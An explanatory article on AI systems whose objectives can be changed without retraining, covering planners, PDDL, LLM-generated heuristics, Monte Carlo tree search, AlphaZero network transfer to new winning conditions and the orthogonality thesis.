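# AI systems whose objectives can be changed without retraining their planners

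## What does it mean to swap an objective without retraining?

An AI system's objective is what its outputs are meant to achieve. It can be a goal condition ("the parcel is in Leeds"), a rule that awards points, a score for finished work, or an instruction in ordinary words. In some systems the objective is a separate part that a user can replace without changing anything else. A car's route finder, for example, has a map and a procedure for finding short paths, and the driver supplies the destination. A new destination doesn't require a new map or procedure, and the routes to it are as good as the routes to the old one. In other systems, training has spread the objective through the same numbers that hold the skill, so there is no identifiable part to replace. Changing the objective then usually means training the system again.

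Engineers care about the difference because they would rather not make a system relearn the same skills whenever its objective changes. Philosophers also care because separable objectives bear on the old question of whether a very capable agent could have any goal, or whether some goals come with intelligence.

### The parts

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and issues a number, the reward r(s, a, s′). Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still makes a difference. The agent's task is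 to make the expected return as large as possible, where the return adds up the rewards to come and shrinks each one by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The function p describes what happens, and the reward function r gives each state or step a number for how much it is worth. Since p doesn't refer to r, the same environment can be paired with any number of reward functions. A system may also contain its own version of p, called a world model, which is written by hand or learned from experience. A planner is a procedure that uses this model when making a decision, to compare possible courses of action and pick the one that scores best on the objective.

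A policy maps situations to actions. Textbooks use the word for any rule for choosing actions, including search, but the narrower sense that matters for swapping objectives is a mapping, usually a trained network, that chooses an action immediately without search. A value function estimates the total future reward from a state, for one objective and one way of acting. A state that gives no reward itself can still have a high value because rewarding states tend to follow it, so changing the reward in one place can change the correct values almost everywhere else.

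### A corridor with five cells

An agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each step it can move left, move right or stay, and the objective is to reach cell 5.

A planner for this problem has a world model (a step right adds one to the cell number, a step left subtracts one) and takes the goal as an argument, a value that a procedure receives when it runs. Given the goal "reach 5", it tries sequences of moves in the model, finds that two steps right lead to cell 5, and outputs them. Given "reach 1", the same code searches the same model and outputs two steps left. It can also handle "stay at 3".

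Now suppose an engineer trains a policy instead, with a reward of 1 for arriving in cell 5 and nothing otherwise. This kind of training does the planning in advance and stores only the results, which researchers call amortisation. The trained policy outputs "right" in every cell, which is perfect for reaching cell 5. But the objective is now built into the weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and the policy has no input for a new goal. If the engineer wants it to reach cell 1 instead, it still outputs "right" and never gets there. Choosing left or right by coin toss would work better, since it would get from cell 3 to cell 1 in two moves a quarter of the time. The policy can't be used to plan a new route either, because it doesn't record where each move leads, such as that a step left from cell 3 leads to cell 2.

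A middle option is the conditioned policy, which takes a description of the objective as an extra input. The engineer trains one network on both tasks, with a switch set to "1" or "5". The same weights then produce "left" or "right" depending on the switch, so changing between these objectives requires no retraining. But the switch has no setting for "stay at 3". The engineer could allow any number from 1 to 5 as input and still train only on 1 and 5. The network would then accept 3 as an objective but might not pursue it well, because its behaviour would depend on how it generalised. It might stop at cell 3, or it might treat 3 like 5 and walk on to the end.

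Real systems often mix these arrangements. Many game-playing programs search some moves ahead and then use a value function to judge the positions at the edge of the search. If that function was trained on the old objective, it still reflects that objective after a swap, even though the search uses the new one. The corridor gives a numerical example. With γ = 0.9, the correct values for "reach 5" are 1 for cell 4, 0.9 for cell 3, 0.81 for cell 2 and 0.729 for cell 1. Cell 5 has value 0 because the task ends there and no more reward can follow. The swap then moves the reward to cell 1 and leaves the old values in place.

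From cell 3, a planner that looks one step ahead rates a move left at 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, staying at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a move right at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. It goes right, and by the same arithmetic it then stays in cell 4 for ever. A planner that looks two steps ahead finds the new reward in cell 1, worth 0.9 after one step of delay. Its best alternative under the outdated values is to end up in cell 4, worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, so it goes left and reaches the new reward. Both planners have the new objective and the same outdated value function, so the different outcomes are due to the extra step of search, though two steps would not be enough from further away.

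### Run time and build time

A run-time swap gives a finished system a new objective with no further training, as when the planner gets a new destination or somebody flips the conditioned policy's switch. The policy that only ever outputs "right" cannot be changed this way. Its owner can do a build-time swap, which means running the same training procedure again with the reward at cell 1 to get a policy that outputs "left" everywhere and is just as good at its job. This shows that the training procedure works for more than one objective, but it is no evidence that the trained policy can be redirected. The two claims are easy to confuse because people describe both by saying that the same system learned to do something else.

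Fine-tuning, which continues training from the old weights, may take far less computation than starting over, but it is still a build-time change because the system gains the new competence through training. A prompt that changes a language model's task is a run-time swap, however long the prompt is, because it leaves the weights unchanged. A run-time swap need not be zero-shot, which means performing a task with no training examples of it and no further training. The corridor network was trained on both of its goals, so moving its switch from 5 to 1 selects behaviour it has already learned, which is much easier than handling a goal that never came up in training.

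Psychologists have long used a version of the run-time test, called outcome devaluation, on rats. In a 1981 experiment, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and used a drug to make some of them sick afterwards, until those rats would no longer eat the pellets. When the lever was returned, disconnected from the dispenser, the rats that had been sick pressed it much less from the start, although nausea had never followed a press. A planner with an updated reward function would behave the same way. A follow-up experiment varied the amount of practice. After the pellets were devalued, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as much as before. Not every psychologist accepts that these results show planning, but the experimental design also works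 well for machines. The tester changes what an outcome is worth, gives the machine no practice with the change, and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

### Measuring what survives

Behaviour can shift in the right direction and still be poor, so a comparison needs a number. Retained performance is the unchanged system's score on the new objective compared with the score of a system built for that objective. Where both scores have a natural zero, the first can sensibly be divided by the second. On "reach 1", the corridor planner retains full performance, while the policy trained for cell 5 retains none.

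To judge a planner's success rate on an unfamiliar goal, readers need the score of a system built for that goal. If the planner succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the purpose-built system only 62 per cent, then almost all the competence carried over and the goal was simply hard. Readers also need the score for random actions, since 60 per cent is weak evidence of competence if random actions would score 55. To count as unchanged, the planner should also keep the same computing budget. If it gets ten times as long to think about the new goal, it may match the purpose-built system partly because of the extra time.

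Even a good figure means little without some idea of the range of objectives behind it. The corridor network's switch can express two objectives, a planner that accepts a target cell can express five, and one that accepts any reward function over the cells can express infinitely many, though not all. No assignment of numbers to cells captures "visit cell 1, then go to cell 5", for example, because the agent must leave cell 3 leftwards on the way out and rightwards on the way back. The engineer can fix this by adding a marker for "has already been to cell 1" to the state, but this turns five states into ten, so it changes the world model as well as the objective.

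The old objective can leave behind a flawed world model as well as a stale value function, though less obviously, when the system learns that model from its own experience. An agent that spent its whole training walking right from cell 3 has no data about cells 1 and 2, so its predictions there are guesses. The planner may accept the new objective "reach 1" and then plan a route using wrong predictions about that part of the corridor.

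Objectives also differ in who supplies the evaluation. The test "Is this cell 1?" is a single line of code that a person wrote, and it never errs. For "design a molecule that binds to this protein" or "write a persuasive letter", somebody has to provide a laboratory test, a simulator, a human judge or another trained network, or the system must work out from the words alone what would count as success. A reliable scorer provides some of the competence the task requires, so a system that does well with one has shown that it can search but has not had to work out for itself what the objective means.

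### The orthogonality thesis

The philosophical claim at stake is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, treats intelligence and final goals (what an agent wants for its own sake) as independent, so that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and he leaves open whether a "rational" agent would need something more. He allows small exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold a very complex goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a stronger form, on which an agent that pursues a goal faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people could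 work out how to make a great many, and on the strong thesis an agent that simply wanted paperclips could do at least as well without any special complication in its design. No one could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, paid or not, so an agent's failure to achieve that goal does not count against the thesis.

Working systems matter to the argument because Bostrom's main reason for the thesis is that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. A planner that takes its goal as an input is a small, real instance of this. Yudkowsky also appeals to mathematical specifications of agents that allow any utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), but these require enormous amounts of computation, and a critic may reasonably doubt that a system able to run on an actual computer could be as flexible. A running system that takes new objectives with little loss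 resolves that doubt for its own level of ability and range of goals, but how far this extends to much more capable machines is in dispute.

Orthogonality is a claim that suitable designs exist, and Yudkowsky says that not every architecture must suit every goal. His example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose objective can only be a direct function of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to rework AIXI-tl into an agent that cares about diamonds in the world. The corridor policy that can only go right is therefore not a counterexample to orthogonality, since it is only one of many possible designs and a bad one for this purpose. Bostrom also cautions that a combination of mind and goal can be logically possible but hard to build.

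## Can a classical planner pursue any goal it is given?

The planner for the five-cell corridor is a toy version of a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given start to a given goal. Classical planning assumes that the program has a complete description of the world's current state, that every action has a predictable result, and that nothing else changes the world (there is no opponent, for example, as there is in games where Monte Carlo tree search is used). Under those assumptions, a planner accepts any goal its input language can express. However, it won't always find a plan in the time available, and some goals are far harder than others.

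### From the General Problem Solver to PDDL

The idea of separating the problem from the solver goes back to 1957, when Herbert Simon, Cliff Shaw and Allen Newell wrote the General Problem Solver at the RAND Corporation. A user supplied the objects, the permitted operations and the goal, and the program applied a general method called means–ends analysis. It compared the current situation with the goal, looked for an operation that would reduce the difference and, if that operation wasn't possible yet, made enabling it a subgoal. The program could solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile of discs between three pegs, but on realistic problems the number of possible sequences of operations grew too fast for it to search.

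Most planners still use a format that comes from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. A state is the set of facts that are true at the moment. Each action a has preconditions, facts that it adds and facts that it deletes. The planner may use the action in state s if s contains all the preconditions, and the next state is

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

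The goal is another set of facts, and a plan succeeds if the final state contains all of them. The formula for s′ doesn't depend on the goal, just as the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process don't depend on the reward.

In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, so that different planners could compete on the same problems. It splits each problem into two files. The domain file contains the world model, which defines the kinds of facts and the actions that change them. The problem file lists the particular objects, the starting facts and the goal. One domain file for a delivery company can serve thousands of problem files, and sending a parcel to Leeds instead of London means editing one line of the problem file.

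### Two towers from one start

A standard test world has a table, some blocks and a robot arm that holds one block at a time. The arm can pick up a block from the table, put down the block it holds, stack that block on another, or unstack a block from the one below. It can lift a block only if its hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top. It can stack a block only on a clear one.

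In the early 1970s, Gerald Sussman used a problem with three blocks to expose a weakness in the planners of the time, which worked on one part of a goal at a time. Blocks A and B start on the table, with C on top of A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If a planner put A on B first, it had to take A off again to move B. If it put B on C first, A was at the bottom of a pile of three, and the planner had to undo the pile to move A. These planners accepted the goal but kept undoing their own work. Modern planners can mix steps towards both parts, so this problem, known as the "Sussman anomaly", no longer defeats them.

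Call that tower ABC, from top to bottom, and suppose somebody replaces the goal with the tower ACB (A on C, C on B). The start and the domain file stay as they are. The shortest plans are:

| Step | ABC tower | ACB tower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Unstack C from A |
| 2 | Put C on the table | Stack C on B |
| 3 | Pick up B | Pick up A |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Stack A on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | |
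| 6 | Stack A on B | |

### Why the planner's skill follows the goal

With three blocks, a planner could try every arrangement, but ten blocks can be arranged on a table in nearly 59 million ways. Most planners therefore use a heuristic, a function that estimates how many actions separate a state from the goal. Greedy best-first search, a common method, keeps a queue of the states it has reached and always continues from the one with the lowest estimate.

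A heuristic does much the same job as the value function in a game-playing program, but it still works when the goal changes because the planner computes it afresh from the actions and the current goal. The planner FF, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001, computes its heuristic by ignoring delete effects. In this simplified problem, actions can make facts true but never make them false. The hand still counts as empty after it lifts a block, and a block still counts as clear after another is placed on it. Progress on one part of the goal can then never undo another part, so FF can quickly find a plan for the simplified problem and use its length as the estimate. Fast Downward, the basis of many later planners, also computes its heuristic from the goal. As Helmert explains in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2006), this heuristic breaks the top-level goals down into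 smaller and smaller subproblems, and the planner can use FF's estimate alongside it.

For the ABC tower, an FF-style estimate is 5 actions, one less than the true distance. The arm has to unstack C before it can pick up A and stack it on B, which makes three actions. Picking up B and stacking it on C takes two more. The estimate is too low because the simplified problem never requires the arm to put C down before it lifts another block. For the ACB tower, the simplified plan is the same as the real one, with 4 actions.

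The arm has only two possible first moves, picking up B or lifting C off A. The same calculation gives the following estimates, with the true number of remaining actions in brackets. (They assume the shortest simplified plan, whereas FF settles for one it can find quickly.)

| State | ABC tower | ACB tower |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 (6) | 4 (4) |
| After picking up B | 4 (7) | 5 (5) |
| After lifting C | 5 (5) | 3 (3) |

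The new goal changes every estimate in the table, which changes the move the search tries first. For the ACB tower, the search lifts C, and the estimate falls by one at each step until the tower is finished. For the ABC tower, the estimate favours picking up B, which leads into Sussman's trap. Putting B on C doesn't lower the estimate and leads to no new states, so the search returns to the state in which the arm has lifted C. From there it finds the six-action plan. The bad estimate made the search visit two unnecessary states, but it could still find the plan because the alternative was still in the queue.

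Hill climbing would have stopped for good after picking up B, because it keeps no queue and moves only to a neighbouring state with a lower estimate. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) ran FF's estimate on 900 competition problems, solving 298 with greedy best-first search and 30 with hill climbing. So a heuristic that changes with the goal is useful, but much of the planner's robustness comes from the search method.

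### Hard goals, and goals that the language can't express

In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. Such problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but no known algorithm solves them all in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. PDDL also allows general actions such as "stack x on y", each of which stands for many specific ones. These shorten the descriptions but make the worst case even harder, since even the memory required can grow exponentially with the length of the files.

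Those are worst cases, but goals within a single domain can differ almost as much. In the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs, moving the smallest disc to another peg takes one move, and moving the whole pile takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575. A planner built only to move the whole pile would need just as many moves, so changing the goal doesn't itself make a planner less competent. Small additions to a goal can also make planning harder. Any tower of blocks is easy to build if the length of the plan doesn't matter, since the arm can put everything on the table and start again. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem.

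A plain STRIPS goal describes only the final state, so it cannot express "never put B on the table" or "have C on B at some point before the end". PDDL3, a version of PDDL from 2006, adds such constraints on the path, along with preferences, which are goals that a plan may miss but is penalized for missing. A programmer can often turn a path constraint into an ordinary goal by adding a fact such as "C has been on B" to the domain file, much as the corridor's engineer adds a marker for having visited cell 1.

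Planners don't always support everything the planning language allows. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford et al., 2024) reports that the event's classical domains included negative goal conditions, such as "B is not on C". These were new to the competition, and some planners could not yet handle them. The organisers supplied a tool that rewrote these conditions in simpler terms.

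Every goal also has to use facts that the domain file contains. If the file doesn't record colours, nobody can ask for all the red blocks in one tower. If its author forgot that the arm drops heavy blocks, plans that involve heavy blocks will fail whatever the goal is. Writing an accurate domain file is a large share of the work, and the planner doesn't do it.

### What the competitions show

The International Planning Competition has tested general planners since 1998 by running the same program on many domains. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) ran 29 planners from the competition's history on 42 domains, using modern hardware and allowing 30 minutes per problem. FF, from 2000, solved 537 problems. Levitron, from 2023, solved the most, with 953. But no planner came first or tied for first in more than 17 domains. In the Scanalyzer domain, almost no planner solved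 more than 20 problems, while System R, a program from 2000 that tries to achieve one goal at a time, solved all 30.

Some failures have little to do with search. In the 2023 competition's optimal track, which accepts only lowest-cost plans, half of the 22 planners had little or no support for actions whose effects depend on the current state. The Rubik's Cube domain relies on such actions, and Taitler and colleagues note that this put those planners at a serious disadvantage. They also warn against using the overall ranking to judge methods, since any choice of domains favours some methods over others.

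*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested classical planners and language models on 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains. Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won in a 2023 planning competition, solved 234, including all 45 about controlling lifts but only 21 about painting floors. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote its plans directly, solved 245 but used far more computation. When the researchers replaced every name in the input files with a random string, Gemini's score dropped to 231. The planners' scores could not change, because a planner uses names only as labels. It works from the structure of the actions, so it can pursue a goal about "xqz7" as well as one about parcels.

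Coverage figures like these can't show whether a planner retains its performance unless it is compared with a planner that has domain-specific knowledge. Language models have recently made such knowledge easy to produce.

### Language models that write the planner's inputs

A language model can write the files that a planner reads. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) explains that this is appealing because the language model interprets the request and the planner solves the resulting problem.

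Goals are the easiest part of a planner's input to delegate to a language model. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) work on video game testing, where one domain file can serve hundreds of tests but each test needs its own goal. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, they gave six language models 90 goals in everyday language, more than half of them from colleagues who had never used PDDL. The models had to write a PDDL goal or, for the 45 requests that the domain file couldn't express, explain why. They were right 92 to 96 per cent of the time, but each model wrote a goal for two to four of the impossible requests. A planner exposes some mistakes, such as a missing object, by rejecting the problem or finding no plan. It can't detect a well-formed goal that means the wrong thing, and will pursue it as competently as the right one.

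Domain files are harder to write than goals, and Balyo and colleagues argue that language models can't yet replace human experts in writing them. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes one remedy, a system that improves a draft domain file by checking it against known plans for sample problems and against landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. Errors in a domain file matter more than errors in a goal because they can spoil the plans for many goals.

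Heuristics pose a different problem, because code written in advance may contain assumptions about the goal. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had a language model write 25 Python heuristics for each of eight domains, given a domain file, two sample problems and some example code. They kept the heuristic that did best on training problems and tried it on 90 test problems, most of them much larger. Heuristics from the model DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of the 720 test problems. FF's general-purpose estimate solved 243 in the same planner, though it did better in floor-painting, with 10 problems to 4. The search accepts only valid plans whatever the heuristic returns, so a poor heuristic can slow the search but can't make it return an invalid plan.

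The test problems had new goals, so these heuristics clearly still work after some goal changes. Which changes they can handle depends on the code, and the published examples differ. The blocks-world heuristic reads the goal at the start. For each block that isn't where the goal puts it, it adds 2, plus 2 for every block on top of it, or just 1 if the arm is holding the misplaced block. On the ABC tower it gives 6 at the start, 5 after picking up B and 4 after lifting C, so it avoids the problem that FF's estimate runs into. On the ACB tower it gives 6, 6 and 3, and again favours the right move. But the code checks only for goals of the form "x is on y" or "x is on the table". If the goal is simply "A is clear", it returns 0 for every state and gives the search no guidance.

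In another domain, Spanner, a worker called Bob walks along a one-way corridor, picks up single-use spanners and tightens nuts at the far end. The heuristic's code stores the goal but never uses it, and always estimates the work of tightening every loose nut. This does no harm when the goal is to tighten them all. If the goal were to bring every spanner to the far end, the estimate would keep falling as Bob walked past spare spanners that he could never go back for. The search would have to abandon those paths and try others until it found a plan or ran out of time.

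Pereira and colleagues made generated heuristics more reliable by checking them as the language model wrote them. Their program looked for states where hill climbing would get stuck, showed the model an example and asked for a repair. In one blocks-world case, two blocks each stood on the other's destination. The draft heuristic gave this state 4 and both possible next states 5, so hill climbing had no lower value to move to. The repaired version accounted for the deadlock from the start, giving the first state 6 and the next 5. The finished heuristics solved about 623 of the 900 problems by hill climbing alone, more than twice as many as greedy best-first search solved with the FF heuristic. Only one of 2,700 test runs got stuck, and the other failures ran out of time. The program checked only training problems, so these results are good evidence that the heuristics work on larger problems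 with similar goals, but much weaker evidence that they work on new kinds of goals.

Other projects balance skill and generality differently. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), a language model receives the goal test and writes a heuristic for that one problem. A new goal needs a new heuristic, so the swap happens at build time even though the search algorithm stays the same. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) instead uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite heuristics meant to work in any domain, and claims better results than the best hand-written ones. If that claim holds up, a planner could gain skill this way and still take a new goal at run time.

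## Does game tree search stay strong when the winning condition changes?

Unlike a classical planner, a program that plays a two-player game has to consider an opponent's replies as well as its own moves. It usually can't follow every line of play to the end, so it needs a way to judge positions before the game ends. If it does this by simulating the rest of the game many times and scoring the results, a new winning condition takes effect as soon as somebody edits the scoring rule. If it relies on a trained network, its judgements still reflect the old condition.

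### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of positions out of simulated games, with the current position at the root. For each move in the tree, the program records how often it has tried the move and the average result. One simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: the program follows moves down from the root until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
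2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Playout: it plays the rest of the game with random moves for both sides and looks up the payoff of the final position.
4. Backup: it includes that payoff in the averages of the moves it selected on the way down.

When time runs out, the program plays the root move with the best average or, in some versions, the one it has tried most often.

During selection, the program has to divide its simulations between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. The usual rule, called UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), picks the move a in position s with the highest value of

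Q(s, a) + C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average payoff so far, N(s) is the number of visits to position s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the program has chosen move a there. The constant C sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried moves. The program tries every move once before it applies the formula.

Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 100, C is 40, and the program has visited a position 100 times. It chose one move 91 times, with an average payoff of 60, and another move 9 times, with an average of 50. The formula gives 60 + 9.0 = 69.0 for the first and 50 + 28.6 = 78.6 for the second, so the next simulation tries the second. That move's bonus shrinks as the program tries it more, so if it keeps doing worse, the program returns to the first.

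The payoff enters this procedure only at the end of a playout, and the rest is counting and averaging. Suppose X can complete a line in noughts and crosses. Under the normal rules, a simulation that completes it returns 100 for X. In the misère version, where whoever makes a line loses, the same simulation returns 0, and the program soon stops choosing that move. The simulated opponent's play changes too, because the search picks O's moves by O's payoffs. The program builds a new tree for the new game, so nothing carries over from the old objective.

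### Programs that receive the rules at run time

In general game playing, a program gets the rules of a game shortly before it has to play. Researchers at Stanford University started an annual competition in 2005, whose games are written in a formal language, the Game Description Language. A description lists the players, the starting position, the legal moves and their effects, the conditions under which the game ends, and the payoff of each final position to each player, from 0 to 100. As in PDDL, the payoffs are separate from the effects of moves. Swapping the payoffs 100 and 0 turns noughts and crosses into its misère version, in which three in a row loses. The organisers scramble every name except the language's own keywords, so a program can't recognise a familiar game from its vocabulary.

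The first winners searched some moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function built automatically from general features, such as how many moves a player has available. Björnsson and Finnsson (2009), in *CADIAPLAYER*, warn that in an unfamiliar game such a function can leave out important factors and even direct the program towards the wrong objective. Their program, CadiaPlayer, used simulations instead. It kept separate statistics for each player because one player's gain in these games need not be another's loss.

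CadiaPlayer won the competition in 2007 and 2008. The 2007 preliminaries covered more than 40 types of game, and in the harder second half CadiaPlayer took over 85 per cent of the available points, while its closest rivals all took well under 70 per cent. *Playout Policy Adaptation for Games*, a later paper on Monte Carlo tree search, reports that every winner from 2007 until the paper was written used that method.

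Random playouts can overrate a move that has only one good reply. Björnsson and Finnsson illustrate this with Breakthrough, a game in which the first player to get a piece to the far side of the board wins. In their example, Black can push an advanced piece forward, and White's one good reply is to capture it. A random opponent usually misses that reply, so the push looks excellent until the search has run many simulations. An improved CadiaPlayer kept a running average of each move's payoffs across all positions and favoured moves with high averages during playouts. It won 89 per cent of its Breakthrough games against the plain version, but only about half of its Connect-4 games. The averages also adapt when the objective changes, because the program computes them during play from the current game's payoffs.

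Some games remained difficult. In chess-like games that progress slowly, playouts can become extremely long, and stopping them early requires an evaluation function. On complex puzzles, the search helped little without a good heuristic because random play almost never found a solution.

CadiaPlayer's results come from matches against other general players or other versions of itself, so they don't show how it compares with programs built for a single game. Specialist chess programs of the time were far stronger than any general player because they drew on years of work on chess knowledge, which CadiaPlayer lacked. More thinking time could make up some of the difference. In tests on four games, a version of CadiaPlayer with twice as much time won 63 to 78 per cent of its matches against an otherwise identical version.

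### What AlphaZero adds

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, replaces the random playout with a neural network. It reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with a separate network for each game. For each position, the network outputs a policy prior, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, also learns its own model of the game.

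The prior enters the selection rule, known as PUCT. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the version used in his Go program KataGo, which picks the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

N(c) is the number of simulations that went through c, V(c) is their average value, P(c) is the prior, and N is the total number of simulations for all moves in the position. The search tries moves with a high prior early, and a move's bonus falls as its visits increase. When the search reaches a new position, it backs up the network's value without playing the game out. It uses the true payoff only if a simulation reaches a finished game.

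Training fits the value to the results of self-play games and the prior to the number of times the search visited each move, so both depend on the payoff used during training. If an engineer later changes only the terminal payoff, most simulations still end with a value estimate from the old network, as in the corridor example.

An outdated prior can delay the search even when the values are correct for the new payoff. Suppose a position has two moves, one worth 0.2 that the old training favoured and another worth 0.4, and the search counts an untried move as 0. If the better move has a prior of 0.2, the search tries it after six visits to the favoured move. If the old training has lowered that prior to 0.01, the search tries it only after about 500. The same delay can recur at every later position where the best move under the new objective was bad under the old one.

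### Moving trained networks to new winning conditions

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) measured what these networks retain when transferred to another game or variant. They used Ludii, a general game system that then had more than 500 built-in games, all represented in a consistent format. The networks could run on boards of any size, and the researchers mapped inputs and outputs with similar meanings from one game to another. They trained each network for 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

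The researchers then tested a network on a new game without further training, playing it against a network trained on that game. Both sides searched with 800 simulations per move under the new game's rules. The transferred program therefore scored finished games correctly, but its network had been trained on the old game. A score of 50 per cent would mean that it was as strong as the program trained on the new game.

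One of the games was Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. In Misère Hex, the player who makes the connection loses. The win rates below, in per cent, cover changes to both board size and winning condition.

| Trained on | Moved to | No further training | After 20 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex 9×9 | Hex 11×11 | 56 | 73 |
| Hex 11×11 | Hex 9×9 | 30 | 71 |
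| Hex 13×13 | Hex 11×11 | 0 | 40 |
| Hex 11×11 | Misère Hex 11×11 | 0 | 98 |
| Hex 19×19 | Misère Hex 11×11 | 0 | 3 |
| Misère Hex 11×11 | Hex 11×11 | 0 | 45 |

When the board stayed at 11×11 and only the winning condition was reversed, the transferred network won none of its 300 games in either direction. The length of the game probably explains much of this. A chain across the board needs at least 11 stones, so neither player can complete one before move 21. For much of the game, 800 simulations will rarely reach a final position, and when they don't, the search relies entirely on the old network's values.

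The zeros alone don't show that the changed objective caused the losses. The 13×13 network also won no games on the 11×11 board, although its objective hadn't changed. Networks for larger boards got through less training in their 20 hours, and a network can score zero just because it is weak. Soemers and colleagues also didn't test a search with random playouts in these matches. It might have lost every game too, so the zeros don't show whether the old network was worse than no network.

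Less drastic changes gave mixed results. In Broken Line, a game about making diagonal lines, a network trained to make lines of three won 6 per cent of its games when it needed four, and one trained to make lines of four won 19 per cent when it needed three. Transfers between lines of five and six scored 47 and 50 per cent, but these scores may not show that the networks kept almost all their strength. After further training, nearly every pairing in this game scored very close to 50 per cent, as would happen if most games were drawn or the same side always won, so the game may be bad at separating strong programs from weaker ones.

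*Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2024) summarises a later version of the work and suggests that any score well above 0 per cent may count as some degree of success. That standard is reasonable for judging whether anything useful transferred. The relevant mark for retained performance is 50 per cent, and transfers to a new winning condition seldom came near it.

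The last column of the table involves training, so it describes build-time changes. The 11×11 Hex network's score at Misère Hex rose from 0 to 98 per cent after 20 more hours of training. By then it had trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for only 20, so the score exaggerates the benefit of starting from Hex. In a variation of this test, Soemers and colleagues reset the last layers before the two outputs, and the network still reached 93 per cent. Much of what helped must therefore have been in the earlier layers, which might represent things that matter under either rule, such as which stones are connected.

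Earlier training can also hinder new learning. The 19×19 Hex network won only 3 per cent of its games at Misère Hex after the extra 20 hours of training, so training a network from scratch would have worked better. A network that moved from 13×13 Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, to ordinary Hex on the same board size won no games even after further training. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the value output may be partly responsible, because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

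Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, avoided the problem by training a new network for each objective. To see how nine alternative rules would change chess, they ran the same training procedure from scratch for each rule and for classical chess. Most of the rules changed which moves were legal, but one made stalemate a win for the player who forces it. Stalemate, in which a player has no legal move but isn't in check, is normally a draw. Under that rule, stalemates accounted for 37 per cent of the decisive games, partly because AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate, since both were now worth the same.

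This was a successful build-time swap, though the new networks' exact strength was unknown because the variants had no established players to test them against. Tomašev and colleagues relied partly on the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. They didn't try the classical network on the other games, so their results don't show how well it would have played them.

### Predicting results instead of their worth

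A network can be easier to adapt to a new objective if it predicts outcomes and the search assigns their payoffs. AlphaZero's value output combines the chances of winning, drawing and losing into one number, so a value of 0 can mean either a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that builds on AlphaZero's methods, switched in 2019 to a network that predicts the three chances separately.

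Suppose the network gives these forecasts for two moves:

| | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Move B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Suppose a model forecasts that move A will win 30% of the time and draw 60%, and that move B will win 45% and draw 20%. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a draw d, then A scores 0.30 + 0.60d and B scores 0.45 + 0.20d. Under normal chess scoring, d is 0.5, so A is better, by 0.60 to 0.55. If the player must win, d is 0, so B is better, by 0.45 to 0.30. The two moves are equal at d = 0.375. An engineer can change d at run time and re-rank the moves using the same forecasts, without any training.

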